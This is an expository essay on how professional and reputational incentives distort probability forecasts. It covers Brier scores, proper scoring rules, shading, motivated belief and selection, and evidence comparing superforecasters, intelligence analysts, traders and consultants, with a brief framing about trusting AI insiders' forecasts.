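# How professional incentives distort probability forecasts about technology, and how far to trust AI insiders

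## Scoring a probability forecast, and three ways incentives can distort it

Technology forecasting means estimating whether and when a technical development will happen, such as the approval of a drug or an AI system passing a difficult exam for the first time. Investors, companies and governments act on these estimates. Most professional forecasters are paid for something other than accuracy. A stock analyst's employer wants clients who trade, a consultant wants the next contract, and an investor wants the holding to rise in value. A common view is that such incentives degrade judgment, and that outsiders should therefore discount what interested parties predict. This view matters for AI because many of the best-informed forecasters are AI insiders, meaning people who lead, work for or hold a stake in a company that develops AI.

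That view is an empirical claim, and the AI record does not clearly support it. In their public forecasts, company leaders expected capabilities somewhat earlier than they arrived, while independent forecasters with good records on other subjects expected them much too late. Testing the claim requires a way to score forecasts and an account of where incentives affect them.

### Probability forecasts and calibration

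A probability forecast assigns a number between 0 and 1 to an event that will either happen or not by a stated date. An example is "There is a 30% chance that the regulator approves this drug by December." "This drug looks promising" is not a probability forecast because it gives no probability, event or date.

A single 30% forecast can hardly be wrong, since events with a 30% chance do happen three times in ten, so judging a forecaster takes many forecasts. The simplest check is calibration, which means that events given a 70% chance, for example, should happen about 70% of the time. Bickel and Kim (2008), in *Verification of The Weather Channel Probability of Precipitation Forecasts*, ran this check on about 169,000 rain forecasts that the American broadcaster published for 42 places over 14 months. Its near-term forecasts between 40% and 90% were well calibrated, but its low ones were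 not. When the channel gave a 20% chance of rain for the same day, rain fell only 5.5% of the time.

Calibration alone is a weak test. Rain fell in about 21% of the periods that Bickel and Kim studied, so a forecaster who always said "21%" would have been calibrated but no help to anyone deciding whether to carry an umbrella.

### The Brier score

The usual measure, which accounts for both calibration and usefulness, comes from Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau. Brier worried that forecasters who are scored may find it easier to study the scoring system than the weather, and may end up "hedging" or "playing the system". *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (Brier, 1950) proposed a score that would give them no incentive to do so.

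The Brier score is the squared gap between a stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Averaged over many forecasts, it runs from 0 (perfect) to 1 (certain and wrong every time), and a forecaster who always says 50% gets 0.25. Brier's original version added the squared gaps for "rain" and "no rain", so its scores are twice the modern ones. On that scale, ten real rain forecasts scored 0.19. Rain fell on three of the ten occasions, so saying 30% every time would have scored 0.42.

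Kolassa's *The Brier score and its decomposition* gives a set of 64 forecasts small enough to work through by hand. The last column adds up the squared gaps in each row.

| Stated probability | Number of forecasts | Events that happened | Share that happened | Sum of squared gaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 8 | 2 | 25% | 2.00 |
| 25% | 16 | 3 | 19% | 2.50 |
| 50% | 20 | 9 | 45% | 5.00 |
| 75% | 12 | 9 | 75% | 2.25 |
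| 100% | 8 | 7 | 88% | 1.00 |
| All | 64 | 30 | 47% | 12.75 |

In the 25% row, the three events that happened scored (0.25 − 1)² = 0.5625 each and the thirteen that did not scored 0.25² = 0.0625 each, for a row total of 2.50. Dividing the total for all rows, 12.75, by the 64 forecasts gives a Brier score of 0.199. Calibration is worst in the top row, where two of eight "impossible" events happened.

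Kolassa also splits the score into parts. Poor calibration accounts for only 0.012 of it. The difficulty of the questions contributes 0.249, which is what a forecaster would have scored by stating the overall average of 47% every time. The forecaster's ability to tell likely events from unlikely ones lowers the score by 0.061. Because difficulty contributes so much, raw Brier scores from different sets of questions are not comparable. Bickel, Floehr and Kim (2011), in *Comparing NWS PoP Forecasts to Third-Party Providers*, had to adjust for difficulty before ranking providers on almost 13 million rain forecasts. One provider forecast for 24-hour periods and the others for 12-hour periods, in which rain is less common and the Brier score is lower at equal skill.

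### Why honest reporting gives the best score

Suppose a forecaster believes that an event has probability p and states the probability r. With probability p the event happens and the penalty is (1 − r)². With probability 1 − p it does not, and the penalty is r². The expected penalty is therefore

p(1 − r)² + (1 − p)r² = (r − p)² + p(1 − p).

The term p(1 − p) does not depend on the reported probability r. It is the part of the expected penalty that comes from the event's uncertainty, and it equals 0.21 when p = 0.3. The term (r − p)² is zero when r = p and positive otherwise, so reporting the true belief gives the lowest expected penalty. A scoring rule with this property is called proper. Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues (2021), in *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions*, call a rule strictly proper when an honest report has a better expected score than every other report, as it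 does here.

Some natural-looking alternatives fail. If the penalty is the unsquared gap between forecast and outcome, a forecaster who believes 0.3 expects a penalty of 0.42 for saying 0.3 but only 0.30 for saying 0. The best strategy is to round every belief to 0 or 1, which discards the information in the probabilities. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) introduces the subject with a scheme that has the same flaw, in which the forecaster's payment equals the probability they gave to whatever happened.

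### Adding an outside reward

All of this assumes that the forecaster cares only about the score. But the forecaster may also receive an outside reward of b for each unit of stated probability, in the same units as the penalty. *Market Manipulation with Outside Incentives*, by Chen, Gao and colleagues, gives a realistic case in which a public health agency uses a market forecast of flu activity to decide how much flu vaccine to buy, and a vaccine manufacturer trades in that market. The higher the forecast, the more vaccine the manufacturer sells.

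The forecaster's expected payoff is now br − (r − p)² − p(1 − p). Raising r a little brings in b per unit and costs 2(r − p) per unit. The two balance at

r = p + b/2.

With a true belief of p = 0.3 and a reward of b = 0.4, the best report is 0.5. Reporting 0.5 instead of 0.3 adds (0.5 − 0.3)² = 0.04 to the expected penalty and 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08 to the reward, so the forecaster gains 0.04 by overstating. If lower numbers are rewarded instead, b is negative and the same formula gives an understatement.

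Even a very small b shifts the report, because a slight misstatement near the honest answer barely worsens the expected score. The distortion also depends on how much the score matters. If the penalty counts ten times as heavily, the forecaster's best report is p + b/20, which in the example is 0.32. If nobody scores the forecast, the best report is 1. A reader who knew b could subtract b/2 from the report, but readers seldom know b.

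These distortions arise only when the reward depends on the stated number. Suppose the forecaster gets a bonus c if the event happens. The bonus raises the expected payoff by cp whatever the forecaster says, so honesty remains best. Chen and colleagues make this point for risk-neutral traders, and add that a risk-averse trader may still trade against their beliefs to hedge. Owning shares in an AI company is therefore not in itself a reason to overstate progress, but it becomes one when the forecast can move the share price or attract customers and staff.

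Often the reward jumps when the forecast crosses a threshold. Boutilier (2011), in *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts*, imagines a mayor who will move a ceremony from the park to a banquet hall if the chance of rain is high enough, and a weather forecaster who is related to the hall's owner. Suppose the threshold is 50%, the forecaster is scored by the Brier penalty, and the booking is worth 0.04 to the family on the same scale. A forecaster who believes the chance is 35% will report just over 50%, because this raises the expected penalty by only about 0.02. One who believes it is 25% will report honestly, because exaggerating would raise the penalty by more than 0.06. Boutilier's remedy is to deduct from the expert's pay whatever the expert gains from the decision. This fully removes the incentive to lie only if the mayor knows that gain, but a rough estimate still lets the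 mayor limit how far the forecast strays from the expert's belief.

### Report, belief and selection

The distortion described so far is shading, in which a forecaster states a probability that differs from their own belief because doing so benefits them. Incentives can also change the belief itself, or change whose forecasts reach the public.

A motivated belief is one that a person sincerely holds but that has shifted because of what they gain from holding it. Suppose the evidence supports 0.3, but an engineer whose career depends on the project has come to believe 0.5. The engineer honestly reports 0.5 and incurs the same extra 0.04 in expected penalty as the person who believed 0.3 and shaded. Their scores are identical, so scoring alone cannot distinguish the two cases.

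Selection can distort forecasts without any dishonesty or self-deception. If a hundred people give sincere estimates that average 30%, and a conference invites only the ten most optimistic, who average 60%, the audience hears an average of 60%. Hiring and promotion can have the same effect. People who think a technology is decades away are less likely to apply to a company that is building it.

Each distortion needs a different test. Shading is a gap between what people say and what they believe, so researchers compare forecasts given in settings with different payoffs, such as named and anonymous surveys. *Do Sell-Side Analysts Say “Buy” While Whispering “Sell”?* (Hirshleifer, Shi and Wu, 2024) compares analysts' public recommendations with what they tell fund managers in private. These comparisons miss motivated belief, because the person says the same thing in every setting. To detect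 it, an experimenter can randomly give some people a stake in an outcome and then pay everyone for accuracy. If the people with a stake still favor that outcome in their forecasts, the stake has changed their beliefs. Detecting selection requires forecasts from the whole pool, including people nobody hired or quoted, or from the same people before and after they took the job.

The three distortions also need different remedies. Anonymity and a heavier penalty for error reduce shading, but they do little for sincere believers, who already think their biased number is accurate. Either the reader needs estimates from people without the stake, or the believers need frequent feedback. To limit selection, an organiser can choose the panel before learning its views and keep a record for every member.

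A bad record may also have nothing to do with incentives. Bickel and Kim suggest that the Weather Channel overstated the chance of rain because of how its software set the probabilities. The channel's meteorologists changed a verbal description, say from "partly cloudy" to "isolated thunder", rather than editing the probabilities directly. The software then adjusted the numbers, apparently treating every probability below 30% as much the same. The statistician Nate Silver, in an article extracted on Judith Curry's blog as *the weatherman is not a moron* (2012), gave a commercial explanation instead. He argued that viewers forgive a forecast of rain on a day that turns out fine, but curse the forecaster when rain spoils a picnic.

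The later data do not settle whether picnics were the reason for the bias. If they were, the bias should be largest in the warm months. It was in 2004–06, when the channel's average forecast one day ahead was 6.4 percentage points too high in the warm season and 1.4 in the cool one. But in the 2008–10 data of Bickel and colleagues, it was 0.6 points too high in the warm season and 3.2 in the cool one. Forecasts from the National Weather Service, a public agency with no advertisers, were on average slightly too low in both seasons, though part of that may come from counting its blank forecasts as 0%.

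### What four groups of forecasters work for

Forecasters, both professional and amateur, vary widely in how strong their outside rewards are and how much their scores count. The sell-side analysts in the table below work for banks and brokers, which publish the analysts' forecasts to win investors as clients.

| Group | What earns them money or praise | When they learn the outcome | Who keeps score |
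|---|---|---|---|
| Traders | Profit on their positions, which requires beating the current price | Prices move within minutes; a contract on an event settles when the event is decided | The trading account, automatically |
| Sell-side analysts | Business from the bank's clients, good relations with company managers, standing among investors | Each quarter for company earnings; months or years for recommendations | Data firms and investor polls, though accuracy is only part of what pays |
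| Consultants | Fees, repeat contracts, press coverage | Often five to ten years, after the contract has ended | Usually nobody |
| Volunteer forecasters | Rank, status, sometimes a prize | When the question closes, typically within a year | The platform, for every forecast |

Traders come closest to the simple model in which forecasters are rewarded only for accuracy. In prediction markets, contracts pay out if an event happens, and the price can be read roughly as a probability. Some of these markets use a proper scoring rule directly. Each trader moves the market's probability and earns the difference between the new forecast's score and the old one's. *Evidence Markets* (2026) notes that a trader who predicts worse than the person before them loses money. Under the common logarithmic rule, moving the probability from 50% to 80% earns 0.47 units if the event happens and loses 0.92 if it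 does not. Outside rewards can still distort prices. GE Energy once ran an internal market in new technology ideas and gave research funding to those with the highest average price over the last five days of trading, so an employee who wanted a project funded had a reason to bid up its price.

Volunteer forecasters have incentives too. In the Good Judgment Project, a geopolitical forecasting tournament, the top 2% became "superforecasters" and got a paid trip to a conference. Witkowski and colleagues show that a prize for first place can reward dishonest forecasts even when the organisers rank people by a proper score. Suppose two forecasters put an event at 80% and 90%. If both are honest, the one at 80% wins only if the event doesn't happen, which they think is 20% likely. If that forecaster says 95% instead, they win if the event happens, which they think is 80% likely. The winner of a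 2017 contest to predict college basketball games described modelling what rivals would submit, then choosing the entry most likely to win a prize.

Sempere and Lawsen (2021) found in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* that the scoring rule at Good Judgment Open, a public site for volunteer forecasters, was not proper, and that tournaments at Metaculus, another such site, gave forecasters a reason to withhold information from one another. Even an average Brier score rewards people for avoiding hard questions. Someone whose average is 0.16 should expect to worsen it by answering any question whose true probability lies between 20% and 80%, even if they know that probability exactly. A low average may therefore reflect the choice of questions as much as skill, so forecasters can be compared fairly only if they answered the same questions.

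## How accurate traders, analysts, consultants and volunteers have been

No published study appears to compare traders, stock analysts, consultants and volunteers on the same questions. The best direct comparisons are between volunteers and intelligence analysts, and between traders and people who simply state a probability. Neither includes stock analysts, and consultants have mostly graded their own forecasts. Most of the questions are about geopolitics and elections rather than technology.

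### Volunteers and intelligence analysts

The Good Judgment Project was one of five research teams in a forecasting tournament that ran from 2011 to 2015. IARPA, a research agency that serves US intelligence, sponsored the tournament to find better ways of combining many people's forecasts. The intelligence agencies also had their own prediction market on a classified network, where analysts traded for points instead of money. Seth Goldstein, who managed the tournament at IARPA, and three colleagues compared the project's forecasts with the market's on 139 questions that ran from fall 2013 to early summer 2014.

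The project's best method was 34.7% more accurate than the analysts' market, with an average Brier score of about 0.15 against 0.23. The method combined the volunteers' most recent forecasts, giving extra weight to those with good records, relevant expertise and strong results on psychological tests. It then pushed the combined probability closer to 0 or 1.

The popular version of this result, that superforecasters are 30% better than analysts with access to secrets, is older than Goldstein's paper. David Ignatius, citing a participant in the project, wrote in the *Washington Post* on November 1, 2013 that the top forecasters "performed about 30 percent better than the average" for analysts who could read secret data. Fewer than 20% of Goldstein's 139 questions had closed by then, so the number probably came from somewhere else, perhaps the previous season. Researchers from the project later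 cited Goldstein's paper for a 30% advantage, and Penn Today's *Penn Scientists Show Prediction Polls Can Outdo Prediction Markets* also gave the figure.

*Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* (technicalities, Misha_Yagudin and Arb, 2022), a forum post by staff of the consultancy Arb Research, disputed the claim. It pointed out that Goldstein had compared the analysts' market with a weighted pool of the volunteers' forecasts, so the pool's advantage might come partly from the weighting. When Goldstein compared one market with another, the volunteers' market did about as well as the analysts'. A plain average of the volunteers' forecasts did notably worse than the analysts' market. Goldstein's team had also picked the winning method after seeing the results of about twenty, though it replied that several others came within 2% of it.

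A commenter then noticed that the winning pool contained thousands of ordinary volunteers and only a few dozen superforecasters. Good Judgment, the company that grew out of the project and sells superforecasters' predictions, confirmed that Goldstein's data had no pool made up only of superforecasters. Two of its managers, Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler, conceded in a public reply that the company's website had used imprecise language and that no data showed whether any superforecaster had beaten any analyst.

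They also argued indirectly that a market of superforecasters would probably have beaten the analysts' market. In the season after Goldstein's comparison, superforecasters traded in their own market, and its accuracy did not differ significantly from that of the winning method, which had beaten the analysts' market by 34.7% a year earlier. This is a reasonable guess, although the two seasons had different questions and a difference too small to detect in one season may not be zero.

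AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* quotes a statement that the project beat the analysts' market by 25 or 30 percent, and that superforecasters beat the project's own public market by about the same margin. If so, analysts with classified information did roughly as well as ordinary volunteers with a web browser when both groups traded in markets. That is evidence against a large benefit from secret information, at least on these questions, but it does not show that volunteers are better forecasters than professionals.

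Commenters on Arb's review proposed several reasons why classified access helped so little. Analysts specialise, so some may have been forecasting outside their field, such as an expert on the Horn of Africa predicting the price of the ruble. People also tend to trust information more because it is secret. The volunteers got gift certificates for taking part, while analysts may have treated the market as a break from work.

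Better-matched comparisons with experts are scarce. In the best study that technicalities and colleagues found, volunteer forecasters and health professionals performed similarly. Only one study, an unpublished extension of the same work, compared a crowd of forecasters with a crowd of experts, and the forecasters' advantage was about 3%. Another study tried to compare the accuracy of written intelligence reports with that of the analysts' market. The reports gave no probabilities, so other analysts had to estimate the probabilities they implied. Those readers' average Brier scores ranged from 0.145 to 0.362, so the reports' apparent accuracy depended on who read them.

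### Intelligence analysts' working forecasts

A Canadian intelligence unit avoided this problem by attaching numerical probabilities, on a ten-point scale, to forecasts in the internal versions of its reports. It left the numbers out of the versions sent to government clients. In *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, Mandel and Barnes (2014) scored 1,514 of these forecasts, which 15 analysts of the Middle East and Africa made between 2005 and 2011. Two experts from outside the division judged what had happened.

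The analysts' forecasts were on the right side of 50% in 94% of cases, and their Brier score was 0.074. Split as in Kolassa's example, the score is 0.240 for question difficulty, minus 0.182 for telling likely events from unlikely ones, plus 0.016 for poor calibration. Senior analysts were better than junior ones at separating events that happened from those that didn't.

The sample leaves out forecasts that were too vague to score or had no numbers, which may make the analysts look more accurate than they were. When Mandel and Barnes gave the vague cases partial credit, the Brier score rose to 0.090, and when they treated every missing number as 50%, it rose to 0.097. Both are still good scores. But the analysts and their managers chose what to forecast, and nobody else answered the same questions.

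The analysts' main fault was underconfidence. Events they called likely happened more often than they said, and events they called unlikely happened less often. The gap was wider for harder questions and for those that mattered more to policymakers. Mandel and Barnes corrected it afterwards with a formula that pushes a forecast f away from 50%:

t = fᵃ / (fᵃ + (1 − f)ᵃ).

Setting a = 1 leaves forecasts unchanged, while a = 2.2, the value that worked best on these data, turns a forecast of 75% into 92%. This correction reduced the typical gap between stated probabilities and actual frequencies from 12.7 to 4.2 percentage points. Because Mandel and Barnes chose a after seeing the outcomes, the same correction might do less well on new forecasts, and they advise other agencies to study their own records before copying it.

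The underconfidence could be an effect of incentives. Mandel and Barnes suggest that analysts are cautious because they must defend each judgment to managers and sceptical clients, and mistakes on important questions hurt them most. These incentives would shade forecasts in a different direction from a salesman's. The simplicity of the questions does not seem to explain the underconfidence, because people are usually underconfident on easy questions and overconfident on hard ones, the reverse of the pattern here. In a follow-up, *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, they translated the verbal probabilities in 2,013 further forecasts into numbers and again found good accuracy with underconfidence.

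### Officials and executives answering surveys

When they answer surveys, people in similar jobs make the opposite mistake of being too certain. Friedman (2025), in *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, collected 63,130 probability judgments from 1,894 military officers and civilian officials attending advanced courses at four defence colleges. They came from more than forty NATO allies and partner countries. When they said a statement had a 90% chance of being true, it was true 58% of the time. About 96% of them would have scored better by making every judgment less certain. They did about as well as people recruited on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks.

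Finance executives are overconfident too. Ben-David, Graham and Harvey (2013), in *Managerial Miscalibration*, used a decade of surveys in which chief financial officers gave a range that they were 80% sure would contain the coming return on the US stock market. The actual return fell inside the range only 36% of the time. The executives gave more than 13,300 ranges, but everyone surveyed in the same quarter was forecasting the same return, so the test rests on about forty outcomes. Those outcomes included the crash of 2008, but a well-calibrated executive would still have given a wider range.

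The officials and executives were overconfident even though nobody paid them for bold answers. An overconfident public forecast from a consultant or executive is therefore weak evidence that a fee or share price distorted it. Friedman also found that two minutes of training significantly reduced overconfidence.

The contrast with the Canadian analysts suggests that accountability makes forecasters more careful, but the two groups also differed in other ways. Managers, and often colleagues, reviewed the Canadian forecasts before they were recorded, and the analysts were working in their own field. Friedman's officials gave quick, individual answers on subjects someone else had chosen, and Friedman notes that surveys measure intuition rather than the quality of finished analysis. The Canadian results might also reflect one well-run office.

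### Traders and polled forecasters

The best-controlled experiments compare prediction markets with prediction polls, in which people state probabilities and a formula combines them. In *Distilling the Wisdom of Crowds* (2017), Atanasov and others randomly assigned more than 2,400 Good Judgment volunteers to a market or to polls and asked them to forecast 261 geopolitical events. The traders competed on earnings and the polled volunteers on Brier scores.

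The market was more accurate than the simple average of the polled forecasts. The polls became more accurate than the market when the researchers had volunteers work in teams, gave more weight to recent forecasts and proven forecasters, and corrected the result for calibration. The polls' advantage was largest early in long-running questions. Traders have less reason to bet on a question that won't pay out for many months.

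That experiment excluded superforecasters. *Crowd prediction systems* (Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues, 2024) included them, using the 136 questions from the tournament's last season. It also used a market in which an automated dealer always quotes a price, instead of one in which traders deal with one another. The table gives average scores on Brier's original scale, which are twice those on the modern scale.

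| | Prediction market | Team polls, weighted |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary volunteers | 0.215 (404 people) | 0.203 (430 people) |
| Superforecasters | 0.173 (122 people) | 0.156 (139 people) |

Superforecasters beat ordinary volunteers by about 21%, even though there were fewer than a third as many superforecasters. The difference between markets and polls was too small to separate from chance. A market of ordinary volunteers and a poll of superforecasters differed by 27%, close to the well-known 30% figure. Two of the four researchers, Mellers and Tetlock, led the Good Judgment Project and so were evaluating their own method, but the lack of a clear difference between markets and polls did not favour the polls the project was known for.

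Market design also affects accuracy. In the previous season, Atanasov and colleagues randomly split more than 1,300 volunteers between the two kinds of market. The market with the automated dealer scored 0.211 and the other scored 0.245, and the gap was largest on questions with few traders.

In *Are markets more accurate than polls?*, Dana, Atanasov and colleagues (2019) had the same people both trade and state their beliefs. Combining the stated beliefs with market prices gave significantly better forecasts than prices alone, so the prices did not fully reflect what the traders believed.

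The markets have done better elsewhere. *Predicting replicability* (2021) pooled forecasts of whether 103 scientific findings would hold up when other researchers repeated the work. If a probability of 50% or more counts as predicting success, the markets were right about 75 findings and the surveys about 68.

These stakes are modest, and the Good Judgment markets used play money. Traders bet real money on the 2024 US presidential election. *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* (2026) found that every betting market forecast the national race more accurately than every statistical model based on opinion polls. In Pennsylvania over the final month, the average Brier score was 0.181 for the exchange Polymarket, 0.206 for the exchange Kalshi and 0.226 for *The Economist*'s model. Markets on individual House districts, which ran on Kalshi for only six days and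 drew little trading, were less accurate.

The seven battleground states in 2024 are weaker evidence of forecasting skill than seven independent results would be. Donald Trump won all of them, so any forecaster who leaned slightly more toward him than the polls did scored better in every one. Market traders may have had information that the polls missed, or they may have happened to lean the right way in one election.

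### Consultants

The only widely circulated figure for a large technology consultancy's overall accuracy comes from the consultancy itself. In 1997 Gartner, which sells technology research to companies, reviewed 400 planning assumptions it had published in 1992 and judged 71% of them accurate. It scored highest on platforms and operating systems (73%) and lowest on business applications (68%). Computerworld's *Then and now . . . do IT analysts ever get it right?* reported the study and Gartner's view that the 71% figure struck the right balance between obvious and difficult calls.

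Gartner's hit rate of 71% means little unless we know how hard the predictions were. A firm can raise its hit rate by predicting that a growing market will keep growing. A rate of 71% might be excellent if the claims had an even chance of coming true, but poor if Gartner had presented them as near certain. Gartner also decided which outcomes counted as hits. The published summary doesn't give a probability for each prediction, so nobody can compute a Brier score from it.

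Computerworld checked forecasts from the mid-1990s and found that Gartner and its rivals did well on established products such as mainframes and storage, but badly on new ones. IDC, another research firm, predicted in 1996 that shipments of Novell's NetWare server software would grow by 25% the next year, but they fell by 9.4%. It also expected the semiconductor market to reach $300 billion within two years, but it reached only about $125 billion, partly because of the Asian financial crisis. Gartner rightly told clients that cheap "network computers" would not catch on soon. Many other predictions were too vague to mark right or wrong, such as one that a networking standard would keep losing market share.

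Later examples show large misses in both directions. IDC predicted in 2011 that Windows Phone would overtake Apple's iOS by 2016, but by the end of 2016 its share was under 1%. techpartner.news' *Do analysts still play favourites?* describes a list that the venture capitalist Vinod Khosla made of mobile phone forecasts by Gartner, Forrester, McKinsey and Jupiter. In 2002 the firms on average expected growth of 16% a year, or about 35% over two years, but the market doubled. Nobody can infer an error rate from such lists, because critics pick misses that make good stories, and a venture capitalist profits from the idea that established experts underestimate new technology.

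Measuring how accurate analyst firms are would take a full sample of their predictions and an outside judge, and the industry has not supplied them. A Forrester analyst told Tech Monitor that the firm reviews its own predictions each year. In the same article Greg Morley, the head of IT at a British company, said he would gladly subscribe to an independent review of what the big firms got right and wrong.

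*Assessing public forecasts to encourage accountability* is a rare example of outside scoring. It followed up 40 technologies that *MIT Technology Review* had named as breakthroughs and found that only four had passed $10 billion in sales after 10 to 15 years. By contrast, a 2002 assessment found that more than 40% of a set of technology forecasts from 1967 had come true. *Assessing public forecasts* suggests that a lack of accountability may explain the magazine's poor showing. But the scorer chose the $10 billion test, and calling a technology a breakthrough doesn't predict its sales. A technology can matter a great deal without reaching that figure.

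### Why the gaps are hard to explain

Selection is the largest obstacle to comparing superforecasters with analysts. The project picked its superforecasters from thousands of volunteers because they had already forecast well, while the analysts were not selected this way. Some analysts may be just as good, but nobody has run the tests that would identify them. A fair test would score several thousand analysts on common questions, take their top 2%, and compare them with the superforecasters on new questions.

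Averages also compete with individuals. Suppose four forecasters give an event chances of 50%, 70%, 80% and 100%, and it happens. Their individual Brier scores average 0.095. The average of their forecasts is 75%, which scores 0.0625. The difference, 0.0325, is exactly the variance of the four forecasts, and the same identity holds for any group and any outcome:

average individual score = score of the average + variance of the forecasts.

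The average of a crowd's forecasts can never score worse than its members do on average, and it scores better whenever they disagree. Ignatius's version of the 30% claim compared a group of top forecasters with "the average" for analysts. If the top forecasters' number came from a pooled forecast, some of their lead came from the averaging.

When two groups answer different questions, similar scores can be as misleading as different ones. The volunteer superforecasters' poll score of 0.156 is 0.078 when halved to fit the modern scale, close to the Canadian analysts' 0.074. But these scores don't show which group was better, because the questions differed in difficulty and the volunteers could skip questions and revise their forecasts daily, while the analysts were scored on the first number they published.

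The groups also differ in information and effort. Analysts can read intercepted messages, traders see one another's prices, and a superforecaster may spend hours on a question that an analyst answers between other duties. Any of these differences could produce a gap in accuracy even if the groups had identical incentives.

Of the gaps in accuracy that hold up, the one between superforecasters and ordinary volunteers is the best supported, because both groups answered the same questions through the same systems. The researchers did not assign superforecaster status at random, and superforecasters in the polls shared information in teams. But those in the market traded alone and were still 20% more accurate than the ordinary traders. The superforecasters' advantage also persisted on new questions, although one season's ranking is only a rough guide to the next. Volunteers' ranks in consecutive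 seasons correlated at 0.38 in polls and 0.20 in markets.

The evidence also supports weighting and recalibrating forecasts over simply averaging them, since the advantage appeared on identical questions with randomly assigned volunteers. The 34.7% gap between the Good Judgment Project's best pool and the analysts' market is also credible as a comparison of the two systems, but not of the kinds of people in them.

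The professions cannot be ranked by accuracy, because the groups whose pay differs most, such as consultants and traders, have never answered the same questions under the same rules. For the same reason, their records cannot show how much their incentives reduced their accuracy. Evidence on that has to come from comparing people within a single profession, where some have more to gain from a particular forecast than others.

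## Reputation: why forecasters move toward the consensus or away from it

A forecaster can have a reason to misreport without any stake in the outcome. An economist who predicts next year's growth for a business magazine gains nothing if the economy booms, but may gain clients and job offers by seeming perceptive. In 1997 the economist Dean Croushore suggested that this motive leads some forecasters to stay near the consensus, to avoid bad publicity when they are wrong, and others to make unusually bold forecasts to stand out.

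Ottaviani and Sørensen (2006), in *The strategy of professional forecasting*, showed that moving toward the consensus and moving away from it can both be rational, depending on how the audience judges forecasters. In their reputation model, the audience uses each forecast to judge the quality of the forecaster's information. In their contest model, the audience notices only who came closest. Neither model covers forecasters who gain from their clients' decisions, as optimistic stock analysts may.

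### Trying to look well informed

Suppose a forecaster has to predict what percentage of new cars will be electric in five years. Public information, such as past sales and news reports, points to 20%. This shared starting point is the prior. The forecaster also has private evidence, perhaps from conversations with battery makers, that on its own points to 60%. If the two are equally reliable, the honest forecast is halfway between them, at 40%. In general,

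honest forecast = w × private evidence + (1 − w) × prior,

where the weight w grows with the reliability of the private evidence.

Once the outcome is known, employers and clients judge the forecaster's ability. They also know the prior, so if they take the 40% forecast at face value, they can infer that the forecaster's private evidence pointed to 60%. They then compare that 60% with the outcome, because better forecasters tend to find evidence closer to the truth.

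An honest forecaster expects the outcome to be 40%, so the private evidence of 60% will probably turn out to be about 20 points too high. The forecaster would look better if the evidence had pointed to 40%. An honest forecaster with that evidence would have reported 30%, halfway between 40% and the prior of 20%, so 30% is the best report for the forecaster's reputation.

In Ottaviani and Sørensen's general result, the forecaster squares the weight on the private evidence. In the example, the weight falls from 1/2 to 1/4, which gives the forecast of 0.25 × 60 + 0.75 × 20 = 30. The shading disappears if the private evidence is perfect or if there is no public information. For a given gap between evidence and prior, the shading is largest when the two deserve equal weight. The model covers quantities whose uncertainty follows a bell curve, so it applies to the probability of a single event only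 by analogy.

Forecasters shade their reports because the audience, besides checking every forecast against the outcome, tries to infer the evidence behind it. If the audience committed in advance to judging forecasters only by a proper scoring rule, which measures how far the forecast was from the outcome, 40% would again be the best report. A published score can therefore protect a forecaster who wants to be honest.

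### When the audience allows for the shading

Employers and clients may learn that forecasters shade their forecasts. Suppose they start reading a forecast of 30% as a sign that the private evidence pointed to 60%. The forecaster who says 30% then has the same problem as before, because the evidence will probably look 20 points too high. The forecaster now does better by saying 25%, which is what someone with evidence of 40% would say under the new convention. Each time the audience adjusts, the forecaster wants to move again.

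Ottaviani and Sørensen proved that no stable arrangement lets the audience recover the forecaster's exact evidence. In one stable arrangement, the forecaster reveals only whether the evidence lies above or below the prior. If the prior is 20%, and the typical error of both the prior and the private evidence is 20 points, an audience that hears "above" should expect about 31%, and one that hears "below" should expect about 9%. Forecasters send the same message whether their evidence points to 21% or 90%, so their forecasts are right on average but much vaguer than they could be.

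Trying to look like a good forecaster therefore leads to poor forecasts, even when nobody is fooled. In *Forecasters' Objectives and Strategies*, Marinovic, Ottaviani and Sorensen (2013) link this to a report in *The Economist* that a group of London dustmen had forecast the economy surprisingly well. They suggest that dustmen have no forecasting reputation to protect, though the anecdote is weak evidence.

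Real audiences probably allow for some shading but not enough, so some shading should persist. Its direction also depends on what forecasters know about themselves. The argument above assumes that they know no more about their own ability than the audience does. Forecasters who know they are good have a reason to exaggerate. Able forecasters have better evidence, so their honest forecasts tend to be further from the prior, and a bold forecast is therefore a way to signal ability.

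### Copying a colleague

An older model, by Scharfstein and Stein (1990), explains why forecasters might copy one another. It assumes that able people tend to read the evidence the same way, while less able people respond to noise.

Suppose half of all forecasters are able and always reach the same view, while the other half choose at random. One forecaster has announced a view, and a second is about to. An audience that assumes both are honest will raise its estimate of the probability that the second is able from 50% to 60% if the two agree, and lower it to 33% if they disagree. The second forecaster therefore has a reason to suppress a contrary view. Being wrong also does less damage to a forecaster's reputation when others make the same mistake, since bad luck can mislead several able people at once.

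Other people's forecasts contain information, so moving toward them for that reason improves accuracy and is not herding in this sense. Copying harms accuracy only when the forecaster moves further than that information justifies.

### When only the closest forecast wins

Now suppose the audience remembers only the winner. A magazine asks for the probability that a regulator will approve a drug this year, and it will write about whoever comes closest. A hundred forecasters have said 70%, and a new entrant also believes 70%.

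If the entrant says 70%, they share first place with a hundred others, which is worth about 1% of the prize. Saying 100% wins them the whole prize if the regulator approves the drug, which they think is 70% likely. Even saying 10%, far below what they believe, wins them the whole prize if the regulator doesn't approve it. They think that is 30% likely, so saying 10% is worth about thirty times as much to them as the honest forecast. Against these rivals, 71% would do as well as 100%, but a later entrant could beat 71% by saying 80%.

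The rivals will notice this and move too, until 70 of the 100 forecasters say 100% and 30 say 0%. Each then expects 1% of the prize, and nobody can gain by switching. The average forecast is still exactly 70%, which is what everyone believes, although no individual forecast is 70%.

In *Rational Bias in Macroeconomic Forecasts*, Laster, Bennett and Geoum derived the general version of this result for forecasts of a number such as economic growth. In their model, an employer pays its forecaster partly for accuracy and partly for publicity, and the publicity is split equally among those who predicted the correct figure. If pay depends only on accuracy, everyone gives the same forecast. If pay depends only on publicity, forecasts spread out in proportion to the probabilities, so 10% of the forecasters predict a growth rate that has a 10% chance. All of them have the same information, so forecasts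 can vary widely without any difference of opinion.

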